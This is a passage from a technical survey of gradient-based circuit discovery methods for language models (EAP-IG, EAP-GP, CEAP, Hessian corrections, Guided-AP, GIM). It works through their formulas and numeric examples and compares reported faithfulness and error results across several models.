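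Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance with three simpler scores on an image classifier. One of these, internal influence, is the average gradient along the blended inputs. If a neuron's activation falls from 0 to −1 and the output equals that activation, internal influence is +1 even though the neuron lowered the output. EAP-IG corrects the sign by multiplying the same average by the full difference in activation, but it still weights the gradients at all the blended inputs equally.

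They scored the classifier's filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern across an image. Removing an average of 3.7 of the filters with the highest conductance changed the classifier's prediction. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images. Internal influence lacks the factor for the size of the change, which could account for much of the gap, so these results don't test EAP-IG itself.

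A single gradient multiplied by the activation best matched the effect of removing one filter at a time, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79 for conductance. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this an artefact, since removing filters one by one is much like measuring a gradient. But this agreement is what matters when the goal is to approximate single-edge patching. The result also resembles the finding that EAP's ranking of the full set of edges is closer than EAP-IG's to the ranking from exact patching.

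### Whether the axioms hold for EAP-IG

The axioms matter in practice because software documentation cites them as a reason to trust the scores. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) introduce CircuitKIT, a library whose recommended default method is EAP-IG, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. They state that EAP-IG satisfies completeness and sensitivity, and cite Hanna and colleagues for the method.

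For input blending, the z² example already contradicts the claim about completeness, and a small change to it also contradicts the claim about sensitivity. Suppose u = z² as before, but the loss is 3u² − 2u. The loss is 0 at u = 0 and 1 at u = 1, so corrupting u changes it by −1. The gradient is 6u − 2, and u averages 1/3 along the blended inputs, so the gradient averages 0. With many steps, EAP-IG therefore gives the edge a score near 0, as it would an edge with no effect, even though the prompts differ in a single number that affects the loss only through u.

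The formula that Seth and colleagues print is a different one, however. It takes each gradient at a blend of the clean and corrupted activations of the receiving node v:

score of (u, v) = (z(u) − z′(u)) · (1/m) · Σ gradient at [x′(v) + (k/m)(x(v) − x′(v))], summed over k = 1 to m

x(v) and x′(v) are v's clean and corrupted inputs. Subtracting corrupted from clean, rather than the reverse, only flips the sign of the score. If a program interpolates the input of one receiving node at a time and keeps the rest of the model clean, the axioms hold for the edges into that node. With many steps, the scores of those edges add up to the effect of corrupting the node's whole input.

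The earlier worked edge shows how this plays out. Node v received (3, 2) from u and w together, the loss was minus the product of the two numbers, and corrupting both edges changed v's input to (3.5, 1.5). Halfway along that path the input is (3.25, 1.75), so the average gradient is (−1.75, −3.25). With corrupted-minus-clean differences of (0.5, −1) and (0, 0.5), the two scores are

- edge from u: 0.5 × (−1.75) + (−1) × (−3.25) = 2.375
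- edge from w: 0.5 × (−3.25) = −1.625

The edge scores add up to 0.75, exactly the rise in loss when both edges carry corrupted values, so they are complete for the node. They are not exact for either edge, because patching each edge separately changes the loss by 2.5 and −1.5.

This version of completeness doesn't extend to the whole graph, because the same signal passes through many receiving nodes on its way to the logits. Implementing the formula literally would also require repeating the m steps for each sublayer, whereas Seth and colleagues say the method takes m interpolation steps in total.

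CircuitKIT lists EAP-IG, an activation version of EAP-IG and the two-gradient mean as separate algorithms. The default method therefore probably interpolates inputs, and the printed formula seems to describe something closer to the activation version. If so, the guarantee does not apply to the internal edges that the default method scores.

### How the schemes compare on real tasks

Hanna and colleagues ran all four schemes on their six tasks in GPT-2 small, along with EAP and exact activation patching, and compared the faithfulness of the resulting circuits. Input blending did about as well as the much slower activation blending. Input blending also beat AutoCircuit's version, which blends all nodes at once, on every task except IOI, but it beat the two-gradient mean only on subject–verb agreement.

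Input and activation blending tied, so exactness for individual nodes contributed little here. With many steps, input blending loses a third of the true effect in the z² example, but a circuit depends only on how the edges rank, and the ranking stays about the same if many edges lose a similar share. The tie also makes activation blending hard to justify on a graph of heads and MLPs, where it takes over 20 times as much compute. Marks and colleagues had better reason to use it, since their model was small and testing its thousands of features one by one would have taken far more compute.

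The strength of the two-gradient mean is more surprising. It averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts, and it did better than two-step EAP-IG, which averages the gradient on the clean prompt with one halfway along the path. On these tasks, the gradient on the corrupted prompt seems to have been more useful than the halfway one.

One possible reason is that both the two-gradient mean and EAP-IG give backup edges nonzero scores. In the earlier network where either of two edges is enough, the gradient is 0 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one. The mean is 0.5, which is also the EAP-IG score with many steps. Where both edges are needed, the gradients are 1 and 0, and the two methods agree again. The methods differ when the gradient is large only in the middle of the path, as on the S-shaped curve. Edges with this gradient pattern could explain why input blending did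 better on subject–verb agreement, although Hanna and colleagues did not trace the gradients to check.

Venhoff and colleagues adopt the two-gradient mean because of this comparison. They describe it as comparable to integrated gradients when the two prompts differ only in small, specific ways. But the two-gradient mean did worse on the subject–verb task, where the prompts differ only in whether one noun is singular or plural. A small difference between the prompts therefore doesn't guarantee that two gradients are enough.

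The comparison covers one small model, and the tests on GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B included neither activation blending nor the two-gradient mean. The MIB benchmark later scored the input and activation versions of EAP-IG as separate methods.

### Printed formulas and the code behind them

As in CircuitKIT, the formula and the citation disagree in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025). Wang, Hu and colleagues cite Hanna and colleagues for both EAP-IG and the choice of five steps, but they describe a path between clean and corrupted activations, and their formula takes the gradients at interpolated activations. They then use the circuits to show that further training on arithmetic changes a circuit's edges two to three times as much as its nodes. This result depends on which edges the method selects, so anyone repeating the study would need to know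 which scheme produced the scores.

Venhoff and colleagues cite both *Sparse Feature Circuits* and the EAP-IG paper for a formula that neither group uses for its edges. The formula moves a single edge from its clean to its corrupted value and leaves everything else clean. With enough steps, this would give the exact patching effect, but even five steps would require about 162,000 forward and backward passes per prompt pair on GPT-2 small. Venhoff and colleagues include the formula only as background and separately present the two-gradient mean as the method they use.

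Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, use EAP-IG to decide which parts of a model to retrain when they update a fact, but they describe the interpolation in two ways. Their introduction describes integrating gradients along the activation path, while their method section describes a path between corrupted and clean embeddings. The formula writes the point on the path as x(k/m) without defining x. The method section is more specific, so they probably interpolated embeddings.

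The descriptions are easy to confuse because even input blending multiplies the gradient by a difference in activations, but the code shows which method is used. If a program blends the two prompts' embeddings and then runs the model normally, it uses input blending. If it overwrites activations during the run and has no loop over sublayers, it is probably blending all nodes at once, as AutoCircuit does. The range of the step counter and the direction of the path show which end the average includes.

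## Integration paths that follow the model's gradients

All the blends so far lie on a straight line, either between the two prompts or between two activations. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *EAP-GP* that many of the gradients computed along a straight line are wasted. Their method, edge attribution patching with GradPath (EAP-GP), uses the model's gradients to choose the path instead. It appeared as a preprint in February 2025 and at NeurIPS that December.

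### Flat stretches on the straight line

Zhang and colleagues measured the gradient for one IOI edge along the straight path and found it close to zero in the first and last fifth. Of EAP-IG's five points, only those at 40% and 60% of the way to the clean prompt are well outside these regions. They conclude that samples from regions with near-zero gradients make the scores noisy and unreliable.

But where the loss hardly changes along part of the path, near-zero gradients are accurate, and a correct average has to include them. Suppose the slope is 0 in the first and last fifth of the path and 5/3 in between, so the true average is 1. The slopes at the midpoints of five equal intervals are 0, 5/3, 5/3, 5/3 and 0, which average 1. Leaving out the zeros would give 5/3, which is too high.

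The straight path causes errors when too few points fall on the steep part, but using more steps would correct them. Hanna and colleagues' circuits changed little when they used more than three steps, so undersampling the steep part is unlikely to be the main problem with EAP-IG on their tasks.

### Adaptive paths for images

Research on image classifiers gives a different reason to distrust straight-line paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) investigates the source of the noise in IG's pixel scores. In one example, the classifier's output hardly changed after the first 30% of the path from a black image to a photograph, yet the gradients stayed large. They mostly pointed away from the direction of the path, so irrelevant pixels kept receiving attribution. On the IOI edge, by contrast, the gradients themselves were close to zero.

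Guided IG, the method Kapishnikov and colleagues propose, changes the pixels in an order that depends on the model. At each step, it moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that have not yet reached their final values. Every pixel moves only towards its value in the photograph, so the path always ends at the photograph and the scores still add up to the full change in output. The method can also force the path to meet the straight line at chosen points, which makes it less likely to pass through unnatural images.

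The name GradPath comes from *IG2* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024). The method starts with the image to be explained and a reference image from another class. It then changes the first image step by step to bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of the reference. EAP-GP uses the same name, much the same notation and nearly the same update rule, but the preprint cites neither of these image papers.

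### GradPath for edges

EAP-GP builds its path as follows.

1. Start at the clean point and run the model.
2. Measure the squared distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run a backward pass to find g, the direction in which this distance grows fastest.
4. Move one step in the opposite direction, after dividing g by its own length so that the step has length 1.
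5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the path has k steps, and average the gradients of the loss at the points visited.

In symbols,

next point = current point − g / ‖g‖

and, up to sign,

EAP-GP score of (u, v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/k) · Σ (gradient of L at v's input at point j), summed over j = 1 to k

The abstract describes the path as following a difference between gradients, but the algorithm takes the gradient of a difference between outputs.

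As with EAP-IG, descriptions of the method differ on what changes along the path. Zhang and colleagues write the path in terms of the sending node u's activation. Seth and colleagues, who reimplemented the method for CircuitKIT, start it from the clean embedding. Computing a separate path for each of GPT-2 small's 157 senders would take far longer than the reported running time, which is about five times that of EAP-IG, so the original code probably builds one path per prompt pair, as CircuitKIT does.

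Dividing by the length of g lets the path leave a nearly flat region, because a tiny gradient produces as long a step as a large one. But if the output is completely flat, g is zero and has no direction. On the earlier flat edge, with output 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and a clean value of 2, GradPath could not take its first step. A language model's output contains thousands of logits, so it will rarely be flat in all of them.

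### Whether the path reaches the corrupted prompt

The update rule doesn't guarantee that the path ends at the corrupted prompt, because it uses only the output on that prompt, and many different inputs can produce similar outputs. The fixed step length can also keep the path from ending there. Five steps of length 1 can move at most 5 from the start, so if the two prompts' embeddings are 8 apart, the path covers at most five eighths of the distance. If they are 2 apart, the path has to bend, overshoot or turn back.

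GradPath can also change more of the prompt than a straight-line path does. On IOI, EAP-IG's blends alter only one name's embedding. But the gradient g is usually non-zero at every position because the output depends on all the tokens, so GradPath will alter the other words' embeddings too unless the program restricts the step.

Zhuo and Ge acknowledge that their path doesn't end at the reference image. They treat the point where it stops as a new baseline and multiply each gradient by the corresponding step along the path, which makes the score a proper path integral. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the original prompts.

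On a curved path, EAP-GP's shortcut of averaging the gradients over the whole path and multiplying by the full differences doesn't generally give the path integral. Suppose the metric is p²q, and p and q both fall from 1 to 0. If the path lowers p first and then q, the metric drops from 1 to 0 while p is falling and doesn't change afterwards, so the path integral gives p a score of 1 and q a score of 0. The shortcut gives 0.5 and 0.17, which add up to only 0.67. On a straight line, it gives 0.67 and 0.33, which add up to 1. EAP-GP therefore loses the completeness that EAP-IG has for the edges leaving the embedding, and its scores can no longer be justified as integrated gradients.

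### Why more steps can hurt

Zhang and colleagues tested 3 to 20 steps on IOI and Gender-Bias. Four or five steps were enough for faithful circuits, and using more sometimes lowered faithfulness. They suggest that ranking edges by absolute score may select edges that harm performance, and that the path becomes unstable near the corrupted input, where the gradients shrink but the normalised steps do not.

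The fixed step length makes this instability likely. Adding steps in EAP-IG divides the same path more finely, but in EAP-GP it lengthens the path, so a 20-step path is four times as long as a five-step one. Zhuo and Ge set the step size separately, but EAP-GP's only setting is the number of steps.

Suppose the output is a single number x, which is 2.5 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the metric is x². Corrupting x then lowers the metric by 6.25. GradPath moves through 1.5, 0.5 and −0.5, then alternates between 0.5 and −0.5. With five steps, EAP-GP estimates a drop of 1.5. With 20 steps it estimates only 0.5, because the extra points all lie near the corrupted end and their gradients mostly cancel. EAP-IG's estimate improves with more steps, from 7.5 with five to 6.56 with 20.

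Zhang and colleagues also state that EAP-GP with one step is the same as EAP, and that with two steps it averages the clean and corrupted gradients. Neither statement matches the printed algorithm, because its average starts after the first step and its path need not pass through the corrupted input. Their code may differ from the printed algorithm.

### Six tasks in three models

The experiments use the same six tasks as Hanna and colleagues, with five steps for both EAP-IG and EAP-GP. The models are GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters and 231,877 edges) and GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters and 2,235,025 edges). Zhang and colleagues give circuit sizes as sparsity, the share of edges left out. Their main comparison is at 97.5% sparsity in GPT-2 small, which leaves about 812 edges.

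| Method | IOI faithfulness | IOI time | Greater-Than faithfulness | Greater-Than time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The abstract's claim of improvements "up to 17.7%" matches the 17.7-percentage-point gap between EAP-GP and EAP-IG on IOI. The gap depends heavily on circuit size. At 98.1% sparsity, or about 617 edges, the two methods are practically tied, with faithfulness of 65.2% and 65.1%, and EAP-IG is slightly ahead at 98.7% and 99.0% sparsity. Part of the gap at 97.5% sparsity comes from a drop in EAP-IG's faithfulness, from 66.2% to 62.5%, as its circuit grows from 2.2% to 2.5% of the edges. The largest gap in the full results is on subject–verb agreement, where at 99.0% sparsity EAP-GP scores 36.7% and EAP-IG 13.8%.

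The Greater-Than numbers are less certain. In the appendix, EAP-IG scores 99.45% and EAP-GP 98.98% at 97.5% sparsity, which reverses their order in the main table. The reversal barely affects the overall comparison because both methods score close to 100%, but it shows that differences of one or two points on this task mean little.

The next table shows EAP-GP's average lead over EAP-IG, in percentage points, across all the circuit sizes in the appendix. This average is steadier than the result at any single size.

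| Task | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 13.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Gender-Bias | 1.3 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Capital-Country | 5.0 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Hypernymy | 7.6 | 10.5 | 6.8 |
| Greater-Than | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.4 |

EAP-GP has the higher average score in every cell, although EAP-IG scores higher in 8 of the 42 individual comparisons in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP's lead is large in all three models only on Hypernymy, and it almost disappears in GPT-2 XL on IOI and subject–verb agreement. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small differences on Greater-Than and Gender-Bias to the simplicity of these tasks. A simpler explanation is that EAP-IG already scores close to the maximum, or to a plateau that both methods reach, which leaves little room for improvement. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 medium, where EAP-IG scores between 83% and 96%, EAP-GP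 leads by 4.5 points.

EAP-GP had mixed results at recovering circuits previously found by hand. On Greater-Than, it recovered the published nodes and edges with higher precision and recall than the other two methods. On IOI, it did worse than the others until the circuits included more than 80% of the published nodes or 25% of the published edges, and slightly better after that.

### Equal steps, unequal compute

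EAP-GP uses more compute than EAP-IG when both take five steps. Each step of EAP-GP needs one gradient for the loss and another to choose the next point, which should roughly double the compute. On IOI, it took 4.7 times as long as EAP-IG. EAP-IG could have taken about 24 steps in that time, but Zhang and colleagues did not run that comparison. Hanna and colleagues' results suggest that the extra steps would have helped EAP-IG little, so compute alone probably doesn't explain EAP-GP's lead.

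That same result makes it doubtful that saturation explains EAP-GP's lead, because if flat stretches were the problem, a finely divided straight line should do better than a coarse one. EAP-GP also changes the endpoint, the share of points near each end and possibly the embeddings at every token position, and any of these could affect the ranking. One control would be to average only the gradients from the middle of the straight line, and another would be to use a path with steps of the same length in random directions. If either matched EAP-GP's circuits, following the model's gradients would not be necessary.

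### A rerun on whole heads and MLPs

Seth and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP on IOI in GPT-2 small, but they scored whole heads and MLPs instead of edges. When they replaced activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, all three methods had the same faithfulness, 1.000. When they set those activations to zero instead, EAP scored 0.883, EAP-IG 0.698 and EAP-GP 0.217.

The reversed order is a reason not to assume that EAP-GP's advantage on edges carries over to nodes or to other ways of disabling parts of the model. But the low score is not a direct failure to replicate, because zeroing activations is a harsher intervention than replacing them with corrupted ones and can push the model into states that no prompt would produce. The scores also vary a lot with the setup. In Seth and colleagues' demonstration run of the software, EAP-IG scores 0.332 on the same test, less than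 half its score in the comparison.

EAP-GP did slightly better at recovering known heads. Its top 15 components included 10 of the 15 heads in the published IOI circuit that the researchers used as a reference, while those of EAP and EAP-IG each included 9. Finding and evaluating the circuit took 140 seconds with EAP-GP and 87 with EAP-IG.

### Keeping the straight line but changing the weights

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, leave the prompts on a straight line and change how the gradients count. Their method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP), multiplies each gradient by the change in the sender's output during that step:

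CEAP score of (u, v) = Σ (output of u at blend k + 1 − output of u at blend k) · g_k(v), summed over k = 0 to m − 1

Blend 0 is the corrupted prompt, and g_k(v) is the gradient at v's input on blend k. This is Shrikumar and colleagues' conductance formula for neurons, applied to edges. It takes about as much compute as EAP-IG.

Wu and colleagues justify the change with a property they call additive order preservation. When the output is a sum of separate branches, a branch should have a larger absolute score than another if corrupting it changes the output more. They prove that conductance always satisfies this condition and that EAP-IG's formula does not.

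For example, suppose one branch is the earlier network, which squares its input z twice, and another branch adds 0.8z to the output. As z goes from 0 to 1, the squaring branch changes the output by 1 and the linear branch by 0.8. With many steps, EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8, which ranks them in the wrong order. CEAP scores them 1 and 0.8.

The proof covers only branches whose outputs are summed, so it gives no guarantee when two branches multiply each other or one is a backup for the other. Wu and colleagues reply that any function is, to first order, a sum of branches. This defence is weak because higher-order terms are what make circuits hard to find from single-edge scores.

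To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task. They used each set to find a circuit and measured how many edges the circuits shared. On IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement, in two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. CEAP's better-justified weights therefore often made the circuits more repeatable, but their faithfulness was comparable to that of EAP-IG's circuits.

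EAP-GP shows the opposite pattern, since its reported faithfulness is higher but its formula is harder to justify. Where a method takes its gradients may therefore matter more for faithfulness than how it weights them. Applying CEAP's weights to the points on GradPath would test this.

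## Correcting scores with second derivatives and exact measurements

EAP-IG, EAP-GP and CEAP add gradients from other points on a path. Zhang and Wang instead start from the single gradient and use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion to estimate what the linear approximation omits. Most of their experiments score attention heads and MLP neurons rather than edges, so they provide only indirect evidence about EAP.

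### The quadratic term

Let x be an activation, d the change that patching makes to it, and L the loss. With one more term, the expansion is

L(x + d) = L(x) + d · ∇L(x) + ½ d · (H d) + remainder

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how each slope changes as each number in x changes. The error of attribution patching is therefore ½ d · (H d) plus the remainder, and the corrected score adds the first of these:

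corrected score = d · ∇L(x) + ½ d · (H d)

The correction is exact for a quadratic. On the earlier curve 2λ − λ², the slope at λ = 0 is 2, so the uncorrected estimate for λ = 1 is 2. The second derivative is −2, so the correction is ½ × (−2) = −1, which brings the estimate to the true value of 1. The correction is also exact for the worked edge from the section on EAP, where the loss was −pq, the gradient at (3, 2) was (−2, −3) and d was (0.5, −1). For that edge, H d is (1, −0.5) and the quadratic term is 0.5, so the score rises from 2 to the true effect of 2.5.

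For a vector of 768 numbers, the full Hessian H has 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only the Hessian-vector product H d. To compute it, the program calculates the gradient while recording the operations, takes the dot product of the gradient and d, and differentiates the result with a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang found that the correction took about 2.8 times as long as plain attribution patching on GPT-2 small and Pythia-410M.

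### Splitting the patch into steps

The remainder is at most C‖d‖³/6, where ‖d‖ is the length of d and C limits how fast the second derivatives change along the patch. Doubling the size of the change multiplies this limit by eight, so for large changes the one-step correction can overshoot. The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and takes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each:

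multi-step score = Σ [ g_k · (d/K) + ½ (d/K) · (H_k d/K) ], summed over k = 1 to K

Here g_k and H_k are the gradient and Hessian at x + ((k − 1)/K) d. The error bound for each of the K parts is 1/K³ of the earlier bound, so the bound on the total error shrinks as 1/K².

For example, suppose the loss is x³ and patching moves x from 1 to 0, so the loss changes by −1. The gradient alone gives an estimate of −3, and the one-step correction changes it to 0. Five steps give −0.96 and ten give −0.99, so the error falls from 1 with one step to 1/25 with five and 1/100 with ten.

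A one-step correction helps little under saturation. In the earlier attention example, corruption lowers a key's score from 6 to −2 and its attention weight by 0.88. The gradient predicts a drop of only 0.02. One step raises this prediction to 0.10, because the second derivative is also tiny where the curve is nearly flat, while five steps raise it to 0.92. On the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the second derivative is zero, so the one-step correction changes nothing. Five steps predict a fall of 0.8, the same as EAP-IG.

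### Errors on individual heads

Zhang and Wang compare the methods by top-5 relative error. They take the five heads with the largest true patching effects, average the absolute errors of these heads' scores, and divide by the range of the true effects. The table gives this error as a percentage. The multi-step correction uses five steps and IG uses ten. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact.

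| Model and task | Gradient only | One-step correction | Multi-step correction | Per-head IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |

On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error. Zhang and Wang attribute this to changes too large for a single expansion. The correction became useful again with at least three steps.

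The IG in this table moves one head at a time, which makes it slower than EAP-IG. Ten steps on Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads take 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate about 25 days on one GPU for each task and call IG infeasible at this scale. That objection does not apply to EAP-IG, which needs only one backward pass per step for the whole model. When the multi-step correction and per-head IG used the same number of backward passes per head, they were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction was better on the other two.

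Some of the remaining error may come from something other than curvature. Per-head IG should get closer to the exact effect with more steps, but on Pythia-410M its error was 17.26% with ten steps and 18.47% with 35. Either the gradient changes too sharply for even 35 steps to capture, or the scores and the reference measurements differ in some other way.

### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises where local repairs, such as AtP*'s, cannot correct it. Their main evidence comes from MLP neurons. They compared the second derivative of each neuron's activation function with the second derivative of the model's final metric. The metric's was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two barely correlated (r = 0.04). Correcting scores with the activation function's second derivative gave errors above 750%.

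That comparison is less fair to local repairs than it looks. If f is the activation function and z the neuron's input, the chain rule gives

whole-network second derivative = f″(z) × (slope of the metric at the neuron's output) + f′(z)² × (second derivative of the metric at that output)

A local correction would use the whole first term, but Zhang and Wang's version includes f″(z) and omits the slope that follows it. Because that slope differs from neuron to neuron, the correlation could be low even if the activation function caused all the error.

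Measurements on Pythia-410M suggest that the activation function causes much of the error. The median error was 35.2% for patches applied before the activation function and 4.3% for patches applied after it. Both kinds of patch pass through the same later layers, so those layers alone cannot easily explain the difference.

The diagnosis is more convincing for attention heads. Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after the attention weights have been applied, so only later computation can cause an error. In a separate comparison on Pythia-410M, AtP* lowered the median error for heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the one-step correction lowered it to 1.0%.

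### Flagging unreliable scores

The quadratic term can also serve as a warning. The reliability score divides its size by the size of the original estimate:

reliability score = |½ d · (H d)| / |d · ∇L(x)|

Despite its name, a high reliability score means that the estimate is unreliable. For example, head 11 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small detects repeated names in IOI. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of any head, but its gradient estimate is 0.174, which ranks 27th. The correction adds 0.230, which raises the estimate to 0.404 and the head to 12th place. The reliability score is 0.230/0.174 = 1.32, far above the 0.3 threshold that Zhang and Wang use to flag a problem.

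Across heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, the score was only moderately good at identifying estimates with a relative error above 50%, with an AUC of 0.70. A threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of these estimates but flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged components had such an error. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had an error this large, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely as an average one to have it. Zhang and Wang report AUCs above 0.97 when they exclude the quarter of components with the smallest changes or effects.

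One proposal is to score every component with the gradient and correct only the flagged ones. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. In three other models, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 7% to 19% of components, and correcting them lowered the median error by only 10% to 30%.

The claimed saving is doubtful, because the reliability score requires the same Hessian-vector product as the correction. Given the score, correcting the estimate takes one addition. Flagging saves compute only if the flagged components then get a more compute-intensive treatment, such as the multi-step correction or an exact patch.

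### Separating one component from the rest

How much compute the correction needs depends on whether the program handles components together or separately. Zhang and Wang describe computing a single product for all components at once and reading each component's share from it. But that share includes the component's interactions with every other component that changes.

In the earlier network with metric ab, the gradient correctly gives each edge an isolated effect of 1. If one Hessian-vector product includes the changes to both edges, the correction lowers each score to 0.5. This matches the EAP-IG score, so the joint product reintroduces the mixing of components that Zhang and Wang criticise in EAP-IG.

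Interactions between heads are large in real models. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured them on IOI in Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads. For the median head, the combined size of its interactions with other heads was 77 times the curvature due to that head alone.

Computing a separate product for each component avoids the mixing, but it can take longer than measuring the effect directly. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the same researchers needed about 19 seconds to apply the one-step correction to 256 neurons. Patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task, so the correction took roughly 8 to 19 times as long per neuron. The multi-step correction with four steps took about 132 seconds for the 256 neurons, longer than patching the whole layer.

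The same choice arises at every edge in EAP. Isolating each of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small would take a separate Hessian-vector product, and together these would probably take more compute than the forward passes of exact patching. Zhang and Wang report that the one-step correction takes 5.8 seconds for all these edges, compared with 1.6 seconds for EAP. The 5.8-second figure seems to be for the joint calculation.

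### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

Zhang, Zheng and Wang's method, Guided-AP, uses exact patches to learn how the gradient estimates go wrong. It relies on two patterns in the errors. Many components have errors of the same sign within a prompt, and a given component tends to be wrong in the same way across prompts of one task.

For a single prompt, the method works as follows.

1. Score every component with attribution patching.
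2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their scores, draw 64 components evenly from the groups, and patch them exactly.
3. Subtract each estimate from its exact effect and take the median of these errors.
4. Add the median to every estimate that has not been checked.
5. Patch the 192 remaining components with the largest scores and use their exact effects.

The median keeps a few extreme errors from dominating. If five errors are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 4, the median is 0.2 but the mean is 0.96. The sample also has to be representative. When the researchers took the median from the 256 highest-scoring neurons instead, the shift increased the error in eight of nine settings.

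Compared with spending the same running time on patching only the neurons with the largest scores, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error on Gemma-2-9B by 17% on IOI, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the gain was mostly in the rest of the ranking. Adding the same number to all the unchecked scores leaves their signed order unchanged, but it can change their ranking by absolute value. For example, a shift of −0.2 turns scores of 0.3 and −0.1 into 0.1 and −0.3.

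To estimate average effects over many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each head. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts and added each head's average error to its estimated effect on new prompts. This lowered the error of the averages by 75% to 79% on factual completion in two models, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' estimated effects were large, and errors on those prompts may not represent a head's average error.

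Where the correction helped, it was projected to need 500 to 2,700 prompts before it beat using the same compute for exact patches. Hanna and colleagues used 1,000 prompts for IOI, so a typical circuit study might or might not use enough prompts to benefit. Zhang and colleagues have not tested Guided-AP on edges, and they caution that accurate scores for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

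### Changing the backward pass

Two other methods keep EAP's low compute requirements but change how the backward pass computes gradients. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) introduces gradient interaction modifications (GIM). When a head attends to two positions with the same information, weakening attention to one only shifts it to the other, so the gradient nearly vanishes. GIM flattens the attention weights during the backward pass to preserve some of the gradient. It also holds the normalisation factor constant and, where two values p and q are multiplied, halves their gradients, because the separate gradients count the change in pq twice.

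Relevance patching (RelP; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also halves gradients at multiplications, but it treats attention weights, normalisation factors and the nonlinear part of each activation function as constants. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large on IOI, this raised the correlation with exact patching from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller.

### Whether smaller errors give better circuits

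Zhang and Wang also built circuits from edge scores, this time isolating each edge. In five of six combinations of model and task, the multi-step correction had a higher CPR and a lower CMD than EAP and EAP-IG. The table compares CPR on four of the six. The last two columns come from Edin and colleagues, who used the same public test set and report values for EAP and EAP-IG similar to Zhang and Wang's.

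| Model and task | EAP | EAP-IG | One-step | Multi-step | GIM | Exact patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.11 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.30 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.57 | 1.76 | 2.02 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.95 | 1.33 | 2.47 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-2B, IOI | 1.28 | 3.29 | 1.35 | 2.15 | 3.54 | not run |

On GPT-2 small, CPR rises as the scores come closer to exact patching, as expected if estimation error limits circuit quality. On Qwen, exact patching does worse than both EAP-IG and the multi-step correction. Exact patching has no estimation error, so smaller errors cannot explain why those two methods beat it. On Gemma-2-2B, the multi-step correction lowered the top-5 error for heads on IOI from 16.53% to 6.58%, but its edge circuits had a much lower CPR than EAP-IG's.

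GIM is the clearest example of how less accurate scores can still produce good circuits. In Zhang and Wang's tests on single heads, it was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks, but it has the highest or nearly the highest CPR in every row. Edin and colleagues designed it to estimate what happens when several interacting parts change together, which is closer to the conditions inside a small circuit. But its advantage is specific to CPR. On CMD, which penalises a circuit for outperforming the model, they found it about equal to EAP-IG.

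## How the corrupted input and the loss change the circuit

Every score described so far, including those from exact patching, depends on the corrupted input and the loss, which researchers choose before running any method. The corrupted input supplies the activations that replace the clean ones, and the loss determines which changes in the output affect the score. Changing either can produce a different circuit, even if the scores contain no estimation error.

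### The baseline's two roles
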